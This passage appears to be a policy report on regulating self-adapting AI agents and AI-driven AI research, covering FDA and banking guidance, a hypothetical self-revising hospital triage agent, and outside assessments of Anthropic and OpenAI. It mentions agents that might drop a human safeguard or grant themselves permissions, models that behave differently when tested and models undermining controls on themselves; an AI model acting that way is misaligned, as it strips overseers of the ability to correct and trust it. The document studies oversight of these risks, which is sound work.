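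The FDA recommends that the plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and the device must keep its intended use. If a change fails its tests, the maker cannot implement it under the plan. The impact assessment matters particularly for self-adapting agents, because changes that are safe on their own can do harm in combination.

An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020 with a plan for future modifications. The software guides medical staff as they take ultrasound images of the heart. Because it has one well-defined task, useful changes are comparatively easy to list.

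The FDA originally drafted its guidance for machine learning. According to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), the final version covers AI-enabled software more broadly but otherwise stays close to the draft. It could therefore apply to changes in an agent's written instructions, although the method it describes suits a retrained model better than an agent that decides for itself what to rewrite.

### Banks and guidance on agents

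US banking regulators instead leave each bank to judge its own models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April, replaced guidance from 2011. It advises banks to validate a model before first use and monitor it afterwards. How often they validate it should depend partly on how often and how much the model changes. In an urgent case, a bank may use a model before validation is complete if it controls the extra risk, for example by limiting the model's use.

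This would be sensible advice for self-adapting agents, but a footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also says that a bank's general risk management should guide its choice of controls for systems outside the guidance. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other agencies, says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

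Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expects other risk-management practices to support the adoption of agents. Guidance is currently least specific for the systems that are likely to change most.

Elsewhere, guidance on agents is voluntary. In January 2026, Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI that recommends limiting an agent's tools and access before it goes into use, then introducing the agent gradually and monitoring it. The US standards agency NIST began an initiative on agent standards the following month.

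### A triage agent that revises its instructions each night

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to sort adult emergency patients into five levels of urgency. A nurse confirms each decision. Every night the agent reviews the day's cases, including the ones where the nurse disagreed, and revises its own instructions. Assume the agent counts as a medical device in the US and as a high-risk system in the EU.

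An advance plan could cover some of its revisions but not others.

| Overnight revision | Covered by an advance plan? |
|---|---|
| Recognise "an elephant on my chest" as chest pain | Yes, if the plan lists new descriptions of known symptoms and the revision passes the tests |
| Ask about breathlessness earlier during flu season | Yes, if the plan allows changes to the order of questions |
| Lower the heart rate at which a patient counts as urgent | Only if the plan sets a range for this number and tests its effects |
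| Begin to assess children | No, because this changes the intended use |
| Skip the nurse when the agent is confident | No, because this removes a safeguard that the approval relied on |
| Write a tool that orders blood tests | No, because this adds a function |

The US and EU regimes would probably lead to the same result for most of these rows. The main difference is that the FDA would authorise the plan itself, including its list of changes and tests, while the EU exemption is less clear about how precisely the provider must describe the changes and tests. The banking guidance would not apply to a hospital, and it would not cover a comparable agent at a bank either, such as one that sorts fraud alerts by urgency.

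Testing would be harder than writing the list. Suppose the agent correctly identifies 95% of urgent patients and the plan forbids a fall of two percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a fall, the hospital would need about 2,200 urgent cases for each version. At ten urgent patients a day, collecting enough cases to test one night's revision would take more than seven months. The hospital would have to test the agent on stored cases instead, and those become less informative each time it reuses them.

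The plan should also require comparing each new version with the one the regulator authorised, since small losses permitted each night could otherwise add up. If 20 hospitals each let their agent adapt separately every night, they would produce 7,300 versions a year.

### Approving the changes or the process

Advance plans may be too narrow for open-ended agents, which are useful partly because they find improvements that nobody listed. A plan written before the HarnessX run on web research would probably not have included the Wikipedia tool that produced the run's largest gain. If every edit outside the plan has to wait for review, users keep the faulty version while they wait, and in a hospital that can also do harm.

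A regulator could instead approve the process that produces and tests the changes, but then it may certify a process whose results nobody has checked. For example, if a regulator had approved HarnessX's rule against losing solved tasks without checking the results, it would also have approved the run in which the agent lost a third of its successes.

Approval could also depend on what a change affects. *Agent Governance for Self-Evolving AI Agents*, a research draft, distinguishes temporary changes, lasting changes to memory or tools, changes to decision rules or weights, and changes to the agent's own permissions. It recommends that agents generally not authorise changes to their own permissions, and that material changes lead to recertification. For the triage agent, this would mean approving the process for changing its wording, requiring medical thresholds to stay within a listed range,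 and reviewing any change that affects the nurse's role.

Approval of a process is easier to defend if the approval expires. A hospital could estimate how long an evaluation stays informative, as Zhang and Esposito did for the job-interview agent, and suspend the nightly revisions if it had not compared the current version with the authorised one within that time.

### Developers' thresholds for AI that improves AI

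AI developers face a related problem because their models now help to build the next ones. Their safety frameworks set thresholds for this ability. In the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, a model could reach the "critical" level in several ways, one of which was to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. At that level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for automated AI research and also covers the company's unreleased models.

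A new model or a set interval usually prompts a new evaluation. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, for example, required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The time limit matters for self-adapting agents because they can change their notes and tools without extra training. But an agent that changed every night would go through about 180 versions between assessments.

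Evaluations of new versions can be brief. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment based mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access.

Outside reviewers can check a company's reasoning as well as its models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. One problem was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative answer.

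METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was similarly mixed about newer models. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Such thresholds have little effect if a company and its reviewers can disagree about whether they have been reached.

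### Separating routine development from self-improvement

Developers also need to decide which uses of AI in research call for stricter control, since AI already writes much of their code. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 proposal for the US nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, separates routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and considers which configurations need stronger safeguards. Configuration matters because the same model poses less risk as a coding assistant than as a system that can also approve and deploy its own changes. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* acknowledges that there is no consensus on what oversight should look like, and is developing guidance with companies and researchers.

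Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI Starts Building Itself"), an essay on a Chinese news site, proposes a more detailed scale.

| Level | What the AI does | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps with ordinary research and development | No extra limits |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolation and saved logs |
| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and changes the system's structure | Limited resources and permissions, compulsory outside tests |
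| 4 | Does most of the research and development | Special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Improves itself in a complete loop | No unsupervised development; the strictest security and joint international evaluation |

The essay criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals for regulation because they start from a model's abilities and catastrophic risks and do not break the self-improvement loop into parts. Its scheme would prevent any single system from controlling the whole loop and require human approval for every major change. On the essay's scale, the triage agent would be at level 2 if it only adjusted its wording towards a fixed goal, and closer to level 3 if it could restructure its workflow. The scale is untested, and regulators would still have to define a "major" change.

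### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of AI-driven improvement inside a company. Over eleven weeks, METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

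The estimate is based largely on a combined benchmark score, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has nearly doubled, six months now brings as much progress as about eleven months did before, so a company that reviews its models every six months would have to review them more often to keep the same level of oversight.

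The evidence has several weaknesses. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to more complex work.

Readers cannot check the most important parts of METR's report. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical for this reason, and notes that METR has close ties to the industry and that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic's stock market launch. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to its models for the analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates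 Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures and monitoring, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The first two reasons apply equally to self-adapting agents, because their risks also depend on what happens between tests and on how people respond.

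In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six members have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require certain redactions but cannot veto the team's reports. For the earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, although it made no redactions.

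OpenAI followed in November, making agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce that it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months studying models during training, evaluation and internal use. They will look for models' attempts to undermine controls on themselves or their successors, which makes this pilot especially relevant to systems that help change themselves. Apollo may also explain publicly what limits its access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

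OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the arrangement falls short of the promise.

Apollo and Transluce will study models inside the company that develops them. A hospital's triage agent may change most after it leaves that company, by writing instructions based on the hospital's cases. To learn the effects of those changes, the hospital would need its own assessors, with access to the agent's saved versions and to patient outcomes.
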